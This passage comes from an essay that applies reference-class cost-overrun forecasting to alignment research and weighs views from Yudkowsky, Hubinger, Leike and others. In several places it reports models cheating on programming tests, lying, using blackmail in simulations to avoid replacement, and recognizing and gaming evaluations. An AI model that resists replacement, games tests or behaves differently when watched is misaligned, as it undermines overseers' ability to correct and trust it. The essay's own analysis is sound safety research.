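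*IdeaTaste* (2026), another benchmark, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models often chose the same topics as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts rated the proposals below the real papers, and the gap was largest for chance of success.

### Mathematics and answers that can be checked

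Mathematics is a useful comparison because its answers are easier to check than most. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them went from open to solved over the 20 months to August 2025, or between five and six a month. Some of the solutions were old ones that people had rediscovered. Jason Willems' *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows the resolved share of the list rising from 35.5 to 47.2 percent since the site's first snapshot. The site doesn't indicate which solutions came from AI.

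Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear up many of the more obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones. If that happens, the pace will slow as the easier problems run out, and forecasts based on the early successes will be too optimistic.

AI can also do research better when the results are easy to check. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, often with software, so an AI system can make thousands of bad attempts and waste only computing time. The results from alignment research fit this fairly well. AI did best where a benchmark supplied the answer, as with the ten failures, and worst where the only standard was expert opinion, as in *TASTE*. But this pattern is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in other ways too. Writing a training method is a different skill from ranking proposals, and mathematics has a huge written record to learn from.

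Software such as Lean can check even a long proof once someone has written it in the software's formal language. Alignment research has no equivalent tool for a claim such as "this model will still behave well when it is more capable."

Some alignment work is already close to mathematics in this respect. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the LessWrong user frmsaul lists tasks scored by a number that anyone can verify, such as making a model resist jailbreaks or finding a flaw planted in it. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and it is harder to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. On this view, automating the measurable tasks would free researchers to work on the others.

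That would make alignment research faster, but it could make its overruns larger relative to the plan. Suppose a team plans ten months of work, of which six have a clear score and four don't, and the unscored part takes three times as long as planned. The project takes 18 months, for a schedule ratio of 1.8. Now suppose AI does the scored part ten times faster and the team plans for that. The plan shrinks to 4.6 months. If the unscored part again takes three times as long as planned, the project takes 12.6 months, for a ratio of 2.7. The team finishes more than five months sooner with AI, but it is still eight months late, and the ratio is higher because the plan is shorter.

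## Which structural features alignment research shares

Alignment research has too few finished projects to show a distribution of its own, so a forecaster has to find older projects that were organized in a similar way. Which projects are comparable depends on the type of alignment work. Before releasing a new model, developers test it for lying, cheating and other known faults, adjust its training and test it again. Researchers in scientific programs such as interpretability look for knowledge that nobody has yet. At some point, a developer may also rely for the first time on a system whose errors people might be unable to correct, either because they can't recognize the errors or because the system can stop them from intervening.

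The table rates these three kinds of work on the eight features from the case histories of reactors, Olympic Games and solar farms. "Good" means the feature should help keep overruns small, and "poor" means it should make extreme overruns more likely. Nobody has measured these features for alignment research, so the ratings are judgments.

| Feature | Fixes for each new model | Scientific programs | First reliance |
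|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated units | Good. Developers apply similar fixes every few months | Mixed. Experiments repeat, but discoveries don't | Poor. It may happen only once |
| Early testing | Good. Audits come before release, though a model may recognize them | Mixed. Small models give quick results that may not carry over | Poor. People can test only weaker or more confined systems |
| Ability to retry | Good. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model | Good. A failed experiment costs only time and computing power | Poor, by definition |
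| Interdependence | Mixed. One network produces every behavior, so a fix can have side effects | Mixed. Teams work separately but may share assumptions | Poor. Training, testing and security all have to hold |
| Duration | Good. Weeks or months | Poor. Years, often without an end date | Poor. It may have to wait for the science |
| Novelty | Mixed. Familiar methods, but a more capable model | Poor. Nobody knows which ideas will work | Poor. Nobody has done it |
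| Clarity of the goal | Mixed. Scores exist, but only for known faults | Poor. Two leading teams have already changed their goals | Poor. No agreed test shows that a system is safe enough |
| Incentive to understate cost | Poor. Delay holds up a product | Mixed. Researchers compete for funds, but few sales depend on a date | Poor. A rival may go first |

The fixes rate best, mainly because developers get so much practice. But they are still software work, and IT has the fattest cost tail in the Oxford data even though retries are easy. The interdependence rating therefore matters a lot, because overruns should look more like those of wind farms if fixes rarely disturb each other and more like those of large IT systems if they often do.

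This routine part of the work is already under time pressure. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside evaluators who often share a single, rate-limited connection to a new model and can't test it thoroughly before its release.

The scientific programs look more like the pioneer plants whose owners made their estimates during R&D. First reliance is closest to launching the Webb telescope, because its builders could test the parts on the ground but couldn't repair the telescope in space. If developers need a scientific advance before they can safely take that step, the whole project's overrun tail is as fat as the fattest among its required steps, even if the routine fixes go smoothly.

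### Space probes and reactors

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known argument that alignment is extremely difficult. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Kraus (2025) describes the book's comparisons with other kinds of engineering in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

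A defect in a space probe may not show up until after launch, when nobody can reach the probe to fix it. In a nuclear reactor, a self-sustaining reaction can grow faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. The book adds computer security, where a defense must withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for unusual weak points. With a superintelligence, the attacker could be the system that developers are trying to make safe.

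Yudkowsky and Soares explain in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, why they don't expect testing to solve this. Developers have to align a system before it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction, and the alignment then has to hold afterwards, in conditions that nobody could safely test. They compare this to testing how a co-worker, Bob, would behave as a dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, but this is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could trick a weaker AI into thinking it had a chance to seize power, but a system that falls for the trick is different from one that finds a real chance by itself.

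A safeguard can fail along with the system it protects. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a Mars lander whose engineers could update its software by radio. In November 1982, after it had worked on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The error cut off the radio link they needed to correct it, and they never regained contact.

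NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had learned from earlier probes, but its ground tests hadn't reproduced eleven months in space.

Yudkowsky also points out that the engineers behind Chernobyl had a written theory of why the reactor wouldn't explode. A commenter on the essay adds that in classified reports, at least two people had worked out how a reactor of that type could explode. The manuals included instructions to avoid the conditions that could lead to an explosion, but the control system didn't display a key value operators needed to follow them.

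These cases are all evidence about failure, not overrun. Mars Observer could have launched on budget and still been a total loss. An irreversible step fattens the tail of cost and duration only if the sponsor refuses to take it until the evidence is good enough. The Webb telescope launched years late and then worked. A less patient sponsor might have had a smaller overrun but a higher chance of losing the telescope. In alignment research, the same difficulty could cause a long delay or a disaster with no delay, depending on who decides when to go ahead.

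Kraus doubts that the comparisons show much, since other analogies support the opposite conclusion. Nuclear weapons, for example, were developed from lethal explosives, whereas the predecessors of a superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. Kraus also sees no clear reason to expect a sharp gap between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. Without such a gap, developers would be more like a team that has already landed probes on several slightly easier planets than one launching its first.

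### The hard parts may come last

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned but argues that developers have mainly encountered the easy versions of the problem. In early 2024, Hubinger described three ways training could produce a model with the wrong aims and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

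| Source of the wrong aims | Estimate in early 2024 | State in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to predict text | 5–10% | Looked unlikely, so Hubinger cut the estimate to 1–5% |
| Further training that accidentally favors a misaligned character | 10–15% | Had happened, but in forms that people could easily detect |
| Heavy training on long tasks in the world, such as running a company | 20–25% | Had barely begun |

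The most reassuring evidence therefore concerns the danger Hubinger had thought least likely. A planner who extrapolates from progress on that danger could set far too short a schedule, much as someone in 2003 could have underestimated how long the last 8 percent of the human genome would take to sequence.

Hubinger also expects developers to lose their main source of feedback. Today they can fix a fault because a person can read what the model did and see that it was wrong. Once a model's work is too complex for people to judge, developers will have to "one-shot" alignment, which means designing a training process they trust even though they can't reliably check the result. In late 2025, Hubinger thought models were still safely below that point.

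This argument supports a fat tail more directly than the space probes do, because it implies that the work could slow down sharply near the end, after easy progress has shaped everyone's expectations.

### What developers can learn from earlier models

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls being nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on programming tests, lying, and using blackmail in simulated scenarios to avoid being replaced.

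Anthropic then tested each generation with an auditing agent, which puts a model into an invented situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A separate model grades the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned by this measure than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Fairly simple additions to the training data and rewards nearly eliminated one group of faults, harmful acts by models working as agents.

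Those scores would also have improved if the models had become better at recognizing an audit. Leike's team tried to estimate this effect by looking inside the models and judged it fairly minor. The team also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the final model was less suspicious and better aligned.

A lower rate of faults may not make up for more damaging ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each failure does three times as much damage, expected damage rises by half.

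Because AI models are software, researchers can also copy one at little cost and deliberately create a misaligned version to study, an advantage no reactor builder has. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that researchers call these versions "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other easily studied species used in biology. Because researchers built the fault in, they can tell whether a method has found or removed it. Hubinger thinks model organisms could already help with the dangers of training on long tasks, before those dangers appear in ordinary models. However, a deliberate fault may be easier to detect than one that develops by itself.

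The dispute over how much people can learn from such experiments goes back to Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. In a reply quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" and to use fairly traditional R&D methods. He accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that the first critical attempt has to succeed with the claim that people can learn nothing from experiments before it. Another researcher, Sam Marks, suggested that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to practice.

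Yudkowsky's defenders reply that everyone agrees people will learn something, and the dispute is over whether they will learn enough. Another commenter calls the disagreement quantitative, because it is about how much of what works on earlier systems will still work on the ones that matter.

We can see how much depends on this with a simple model. Suppose that the difficulty of first reliance roughly follows a bell curve, and that its correlation with the difficulty of the systems already tested is r. Once researchers have learned everything they can from those systems, the remaining spread, as a share of the original spread, is

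√(1 − r²)

If r is 0.9, 44 percent of the original spread remains, so testing has removed more than half of the uncertainty. If r is 0.5, 87 percent remains, however carefully the researchers tested the earlier systems.

Tests also reduce uncertainty less when the new system is further removed from the ones tested. Suppose that r is 0.9 between neighboring generations and that the correlations multiply. Across five generations, r falls to 0.59, and 81 percent of the uncertainty remains. Testing every generation, and pausing long enough to use the results, is therefore much more valuable than having tested a much earlier one. But nobody knows what r is. Leike's results suggest that it has been fairly high from one generation to the next, while Hubinger's argument gives a reason to expect a drop when people can no longer judge a model's work.

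### Whether AI can do the remaining work

Leike's plan requires a system that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. People wouldn't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could read and understand the system's work because it would be at about human level in a field they know. The system could also run far more experiments than people have time for, and repeat the most interesting ones.

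By January 2026, Anthropic had moved some way toward automating alignment research. Claude wrote almost all of the research code and did most of the reading of test transcripts. In an informal poll around November 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. This implies that they thought the tools made the remaining staff at least 11 to 33 percent more productive, which is a useful gain but far from full automation. Models have improved a lot since then.

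In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sees a real chance of success but many ways to fail. According to a summary of the essay, three conditions matter most: people must be able to evaluate the research, the AI must not be scheming against them, and the work must get enough resources. Carlsmith would begin with empirical research, where experiments give stronger feedback, and use the results to make progress on conceptual questions that are harder to judge.

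*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even well-meaning research agents could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment, because alignment research includes many vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. Leike acknowledges that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. But Leike thinks researchers can get around part of the problem by letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and replicating the best ones.

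A commenter on Leike's essay explains that replication may not be enough, because human scientists catch each other's mistakes partly by making different ones, while copies of one model tend to share theirs. The commenter adds that research requires judgment throughout, from designing the code to choosing what to plot, so people can't isolate the doubtful parts and check only those. If a hundred copies of the same model repeated an experiment, they could all make the same mistake, just as a hundred turbines built from one faulty drawing would share its fault.

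Hubinger supports automation too, but warns that developers may have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust the automated researcher, and that a race could leave it too little time to finish. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that researchers who make AI more capable get objective feedback, such as revenue, and can recover from failure, while alignment researchers depend on human judgment that may be wrong and may not get a second try. If the commenter is right, automation could bring the deadline for alignment forward faster than it speeds up the work.

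AI labor should therefore help more with routine fixes and the experimental parts of the science than with first reliance. If people can no longer check an automated researcher's work, handing the research over to it is itself a case of first reliance.

### The steam engine, Apollo, and P versus NP

People who disagree about the difficulty of alignment often refer to a diagram by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. It has five marks, from easiest to hardest: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

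A commenter on *IABIED book review* explains that Olah spreads probability across the scale of difficulty instead of picking one point on it. Better methods then deal with the easy cases first and the harder ones later. Hubinger would put alignment near the steam engine if developers only had to train away faults they can easily detect. But he thinks it is still quite possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo, and is somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

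Each mark is in effect a reference class with one member. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from early 2026, makes the choice more explicit by estimating the effort behind each one.

| Case | Estimated effort (person-years) | What progress required |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Better valves, inspections and a new branch of physics |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million | Engineering on an enormous scale |
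| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000–60,000 in total | New ideas that money can't easily buy |
| Alignment, 2001 to early 2026 | 3,600–27,000 so far | Disputed |

These figures are very rough, since the author got them mostly by asking AI models. The author places alignment between the steam engine and Apollo and guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 percent of the work. Given the range for effort so far, the total would be 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The low end would make alignment about as big as steam engine safety, and the high end about nine times the upper estimate for steam.

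A program to solve a hard problem can still finish near its budget if its planners knew how big it would be. The risk comes from budgeting for one level of difficulty and facing a higher one. If a sponsor sets aside 30,000 person-years for a steam engine problem and it turns out to be an Apollo problem, the work will need more than 100 times as much effort, a larger ratio than almost any in the project databases.

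The scale also leaves out whether people can try again after a failure. Early steam boilers often exploded and killed people, but engineers could still build better ones. A problem no harder than steam engine safety could still end in disaster if the first serious failure prevented a second attempt.

### Is alignment too unusual to compare?

Another commenter on *IABIED book review* objects to treating AI as one more powerful technology, like nuclear energy or the internet, and calling this the outside view. The commenter sees this as just one analogy somebody picked. The same criticism applies to Olah's marks, and some would go further and say alignment is too unusual for any reference class.

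Managers often say their own projects are unique, and they are usually wrong. In *Uniqueness Bias* (2024), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked 365 organizations for records of finished IT projects, and 34 had suitable data. The team then interviewed the leaders of 219 recent projects that cost between $77,000 and $4.5 billion. Each leader rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

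For the 167 projects with cost data, each additional rating point was associated with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun, with a 95 percent range of roughly 1 to 9. The fitted line gives an average cost of 0.94 times the estimate for projects rated 1 and 1.38 times for projects rated 10. Over the same range, the chance of going at least 76 percent over budget rose from 1 percent to 37 percent. The paper's published coefficients imply about 30 percent for projects rated 10, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the increase is large either way.

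*The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) then compared the 59 projects rated 7 or higher with 6,219 others and found a similar earlier project for every one. One manager had given a 10 to the installation of a standard software package because nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before, although the company already ran it at nearly 1,000 other locations.

Whether believing in uniqueness *causes* overruns is less clear. The leaders rated their projects after completion, and some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. *The Uniqueness Trap* describes the bias as the cause, but the longer paper says its statistics can't rule out the reverse. Only 23 of the 219 projects were rated 9 or 10, so the estimate for the top of the scale depends on few cases. The team also found no link between uniqueness ratings and schedule overrun in the 108 projects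 with schedule data, and lateness may matter more than cost for alignment research.

A bigger limitation is that every project in the sample had a precedent. The study is good evidence that people claim uniqueness too easily, but it can't show how a truly unprecedented project would turn out.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that such projects hardly exist, and that even Apollo wasn't one. NASA's leaders insisted that hundreds of earlier spaceflights had already provided the basic knowledge and technology for a Moon landing. Alignment research may not have the basic knowledge it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI lacks the strong predictive theories that sometimes let engineers succeed on the first try, and even Leike calls aligning systems that people can't understand an unsolved problem.

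A forecaster can still learn from imperfect comparisons. In 2004, a Swedish official needed to know how much the nuclear industry should pay into a fund for dismantling its reactors and storing the waste. No country had carried out such a program, and Flyvbjerg first said that he couldn't help. The official suggested using Flyvbjerg's data on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a floor, on the assumption that the nuclear work would be riskier, and adjusting the payments later. That assumption seems to have been right, since nuclear waste storage has a much larger average overrun than roads or rail in the Oxford data. But using the floor as a forecast would have been far too optimistic.

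Flyvbjerg and colleagues also recommend breaking an unusual project into parts that have precedents. This works fairly well for the routine fixes and the scientific programs. For first reliance, the objection that the project is unique still largely holds, because a model that recognizes an evaluation may behave better than it otherwise would, whereas inspecting a weld doesn't make it stronger. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models were starting to cheat more and to learn when people were evaluating them.

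This can make a passed test much less informative. Suppose a new system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and safe systems always pass. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2 percent. If dangerous systems often recognize the test and it catches only 30 percent of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 15 percent. Passing five such tests would lower it to about 4 percent if the tests failed independently. But if a system that recognizes one test recognizes them all, the chance stays at 15 percent.

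People have experience with subjects who respond to tests. Yudkowsky's example is that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion. But banks and armies don't record their experience as ratios of actual to estimated cost, so it doesn't help much in estimating the size of an overrun.

Interpretability could make the comparison with ordinary engineering more useful again. Hubinger points out that a more capable model can be better at acting aligned during a test, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test. If researchers can reliably detect those thoughts, checking a model will be more like inspecting a weld.

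## Turning the comparison into a prior

An overrun is an error in an estimate, so a hard problem doesn't necessarily overrun. If a team expects a problem to take forty years and solves it in forty, the ratio of actual to expected time is 1.0. A programmer who expects to fix an easy bug in two days but needs two weeks has a ratio of 7. Even if alignment is extremely difficult, that is little reason to expect overruns unless the people who plan the work underestimate the difficulty.

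### Something to multiply

Before construction starts, a solar farm has a budget, a date when it was approved, and a clear test of whether the farm works. Alignment research as a whole has none of these. The essay *How hard a problem is alignment* implied a total effort of anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000 person-years, a 15-fold range. Even for the riskier projects in the Oxford database, the fitted curve gives only about a 2 percent chance of an overrun ratio above 15. A forecaster's choice of starting estimate can therefore affect the forecast more than the project data do.

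The forecaster first has to write down an estimate and a test of success, which requires a more specific goal than "solve alignment." For example, ten researchers might plan to spend two years building a monitor that catches 95 percent of the deceptive answers an outside evaluator has planted in a new model. The estimate is 20 researcher-years, and the evaluator decides whether the team has finished.

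The forecaster also has to keep the old estimate when a new one appears. If each new forecast replaces the last, nobody records an overrun, even when the date keeps slipping, as in the decades-old joke that fusion power is always thirty years away.

### Forecasting from a reference class

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that planners are too optimistic because they build estimates from the details of their own project and pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and decides where the new project belongs in it. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) stresses that this makes the budget more realistic but doesn't make the project cheaper.

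Flyvbjerg and colleagues retell a story in which Kahneman himself ignored this kind of evidence. He and several others planned to write a textbook in about two years. The one member with much experience of such projects couldn't recall any that had taken less than seven years, and said that about 40 percent never finished. The group carried on anyway and finished eight years later, for a schedule ratio of 4.

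Brown, Lux and Cowan, in *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to Fusion power plant cost estimates*, describe a version that also uses the team's own opinion. The forecaster estimates r, the correlation between such opinions and actual results, and moves the team's guess toward the class average:

forecast = class average + r × (team's guess − class average)

If similar projects cost 2.0 times their estimates on average, the team expects 1.2, and r is 0.3, the forecast is 2.0 − 0.3 × (2.0 − 1.2), or 1.76. In a fat-tailed class, the average may be unstable or not exist, so the median is a safer starting point.

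*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the first practical use of the method. In 2004, reviewers applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a budget of £320 million. They calculated an 80 percent chance that £400 million would be enough, but warned that this figure was probably too low because the method's standard corrections applied to projects closer to a decision to build. According to Brown and his co-authors, the line opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. This result doesn't refute the method, since one project in five should exceed an 80 percent forecast, but the line cost 57 percent more than the £400 million estimate, which supports the reviewers' warning.

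### Does it improve forecasts?

The most direct evidence comes from Britain, which made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) studied 39 large transport projects that the British government approved afterwards. They overran by 5 percent on average, compared with 38 percent in an earlier government study of 50 public projects. Of the 39, 62 percent finished within a budget that was supposed to be enough half the time. Among 68 American projects that didn't use the method, 53 percent finished within a budget that was supposed to be enough 70 percent of the time.

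This is encouraging, but the British comparison has weaknesses. The two groups contained different kinds of projects, and Park could include only completed projects. The new budgets also included extra money, so overruns would have fallen even if nobody had become better at telling risky projects from safe ones.

The spread of the results suggests that the method may mostly have moved the average to about the right place without getting rid of the tail. The standard deviation of the British overruns was about 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American ones, and the worst British project overran by 176 percent.

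*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found mostly favorable results for the method, with some important exceptions. For 420 Turkish public buildings, the method gave the best forecasts before design, but other statistical methods did better afterwards. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that reference class forecasting beat two standard methods on both cost and time, but according to the review, only when the past projects were similar enough. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, which followed a large Danish public project, found no gain in accuracy.

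The review also cites a 2017 literature survey that found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method outside engineering. Applying the method to alignment research is therefore an extrapolation.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the method works when planners understate costs on purpose. Flyvbjerg expected it to be of little use, while Kahneman thought it would help as long as an independent agency did the checking. Park's results fit Kahneman's view better. But planners who know that a reviewer will add 40 percent can lower their own figure in advance.

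With cautious teams, the opposite danger is correcting too much. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) attributes deliberate understatement mainly to big, political projects and honest optimism mainly to small ones. A correction based on railways therefore includes the effects of lobbying, which may not apply to a research team's private plan. If the team has already doubled its first guess to be safe, applying the full correction counts the same risk twice.

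### The choice of class

The most serious objection is that the choice of reference class largely determines the answer. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg 2013) reports average overruns of 20 percent for roads and 45 percent for rail across 20 countries. Paul Chapman's study of Swedish road and rail projects found a typical overrun of 2.7 percent. A Swedish railway planner could defend either class, since the Swedish projects are from the same country and the international ones are more varied.

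The projects in a narrow class are more similar, but there are usually fewer of them, and an unprecedented technology has no class of its own. Brown and his co-authors doubt that there will ever be enough fusion plants for the statistics. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* goes further and describes the method as inapplicable to nuclear plants with radically different designs.

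A forecaster can choose the reference class by a project's features instead of its name. A team at ETH Zurich led by Lingxi Tang did this to predict how quickly the cost of fusion plants would fall. Because the plants would be large, extremely complex and partly customized, the team expected each doubling of experience to cut costs by 2 to 8 percent. IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* quotes Tang on the large gap between this range and earlier assumptions. After ten doublings, a fusion plant would be 18 to 57 percent cheaper, while solar panels, at their usual 20 percent per doubling, would be 89 percent cheaper. Nobody can check the fusion forecast yet, but it shows how a forecaster can use past projects of a different type.

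The table shows how much the choice could matter for alignment research. Some of the figures for ten times the estimate come from extending a fitted curve well beyond most of the data.

| Reference class | Chance of exceeding 3 times the estimate | Chance of exceeding 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Modular projects | 1.3% | 0.06% |
| IT projects | 7% | 1.6% |
| All non-modular projects, pooled | 10% | 3% |
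| Nuclear plants and waste stores | 20% | 1% |
| Pioneer plants, estimated during R&D | 24% | 5% |

The last row is based on only seven estimates. It also depends on the assumptions that RAND's ratios of estimated to actual cost followed a bell curve and that, beyond three times the estimate, the tail has the same exponent as IT's, 1.3. Even the ranking depends on the size of overrun a planner is worried about, since nuclear projects are more likely than the pooled group to triple in cost but less likely to reach ten times the estimate.

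### Mixing thin and fat tails

A forecaster who can't decide between classes can use several at once, with a weight for how likely the project is to behave like each:

P(X > x) = w₁P₁(X > x) + w₂P₂(X > x) + …

The weights add up to 1. Mixing the classes lets two people see where they disagree by comparing their weights, though it doesn't settle which class is right.

As an illustration, take the two groups from the 2026 paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. The thin-tailed class has an 8.3 percent chance of passing 1.5 times the estimate and a tail exponent α of 2.63. The fat-tailed class has an 18.7 percent chance and an α of 0.97. Both exponents are uncertain, and the second is probably too low for most project types other than IT. If each tail follows a power law from 1.5, then

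P(X > 10) = P(X > 1.5) × (10/1.5)^−α

This gives 0.06 percent for the thin class and 3 percent for the fat class. With 90 percent of the weight on the thin class and 10 percent on the fat one, the chance is 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 3, or about 0.35 percent, and the fat class contributes 85 percent of that risk.

Averaging the exponents instead of using a mixture substantially understates the risk of extreme overruns. With even weights, the mixture gives a 1.5 percent chance of exceeding ten times the estimate. A single curve with the average tail share and the average exponent gives only about 0.4 percent.

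### Updating when a project runs late

The weights should change as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule multiplies each class's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the forecaster starts with even odds and the project passes 1.5 times its estimate. The new weight on the fat class is

18.7 / (18.7 + 8.3) = 69 percent

If the project passes 3 times its estimate, the weight on the fat class rises to 88 percent, because a project in the fat class had a 9.5 percent chance of overrunning that much and one in the thin class had only a 1.3 percent chance.

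A project therefore becomes more likely to double its cost again as its overrun grows. The chance is 40 percent at 1.5 times the estimate, 47 percent at 3 times, and about 50 percent at 6 times, so a large overrun is not a sign that the project is nearly finished.

A project that finishes below 1.5 times its estimate lowers the weight on the fat class only from 50 to 47 percent, because most projects in both classes finish below that level. If a research group's projects all belong to the same class, it takes about 16 such results to cancel the effect of one project that exceeds 3 times its estimate. A short run of alignment projects finished on time would therefore be weak evidence of a thin tail.

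### Which conclusions survive

The project databases mostly leave out work that never finished, so the forecaster also needs a separate chance, q, that the project never succeeds:

P(not finished by x times the estimate) = q + (1 − q) × P(X > x)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Past 1.5 times | Past 3 times | Past 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 14% | 5% | 1.5% |
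| 10% on the fat class | 9% | 2% | 0.35% |
| 90% on the fat class | 18% | 9% | 2.7% |
| Even weights, fat α of 1.3 | 14% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Even weights, thin α of 2.0 | 14% | 6% | 1.6% |
| Even weights, 10% never succeed | 22% | 15% | 11% |

The chance of exceeding ten times the estimate ranges from 0.35 to 11 percent, so no single figure for it deserves much trust. The chance of never succeeding matters most, but the databases have the least information about it. The thin class's exponent hardly matters.

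In every case, the fat class accounts for most of the extreme overruns among finished projects unless its weight is tiny. With the original exponents, a weight of 2 percent is enough to give it half the risk of passing ten times the estimate, and with a fat α of 1.3 the weight needed is still less than 4 percent. A large overrun is also a bad sign for the rest of the project in every case. If a project starts with a 10 percent chance of never succeeding, that chance rises to about two in three once it has passed 3 times its estimate without finishing.

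### Separate priors for the three kinds of alignment work

A single prior for alignment research would mix work that takes weeks with work that nobody knows how to do, so the forecasts below treat fixes for new models, scientific programs and first reliance separately. They concern effort (researchers' time and computing power), and their weights are judgments.

If fixes rarely disturb each other, a forecaster might give the modular class a weight of 75 percent and IT a weight of 25 percent. For IT, the tail share is 18.3 percent and α is 1.3. The chance of exceeding the estimate is then 11 percent for 1.5 times the estimate, 3 percent for 3 times, and 0.4 percent for 10 times. Developers make many such fixes, so they could soon replace these borrowed figures with their own.

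Pioneer plants are the closest class to the scientific programs. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the actual figure should be more than 1.5 times the estimate for about 78 percent of estimates made during R&D. The comparison is imperfect because the plants all got built, whereas a scientific idea may be wrong.

| Chance that the program never succeeds | Past 1.5 times | Past 3 times | Past 10 times |
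|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 31% | 15% |
| 30% | 85% | 47% | 34% |
| 50% | 89% | 62% | 53% |

The Oxford figures would have been far too optimistic here, partly because they measure overruns from the final decision to build. Researchers usually make their promises much earlier in a program.

First reliance has neither a reference class nor an agreed estimate. If it has to wait for the science, a forecaster can use the overruns of the scientific programs as a floor, much as the Swedish official used ordinary transport projects for nuclear waste. If the science has a 30 percent chance of never succeeding, the whole effort has at most a 53 percent chance of finishing within three times the science's planned effort, however smoothly the fixes go.

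Delays need to be estimated separately from overruns in cost or effort. Among the nuclear projects behind the Swiss forecast, delays had a thinner tail than cost overruns, probably because builders can often spend money to save time. A research team that lacks the right idea may not be able to do that, so its delays could be closer to its effort overruns than a builder's delays are to its cost overruns.

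### What to do with a fat tail

With a fat tail, planners should budget for a high percentile instead of the average. Cantarelli and her co-authors report Flyvbjerg's figures for rail, which show that a sponsor has to add 40 percent to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68 percent to cut the risk of an overrun to one in ten. The table shows the budget each illustrative class would need, as a multiple of the estimate.

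| Accepted risk of running out | Thin class | Even weights | Fat class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 3.4 | 15 | 31 |

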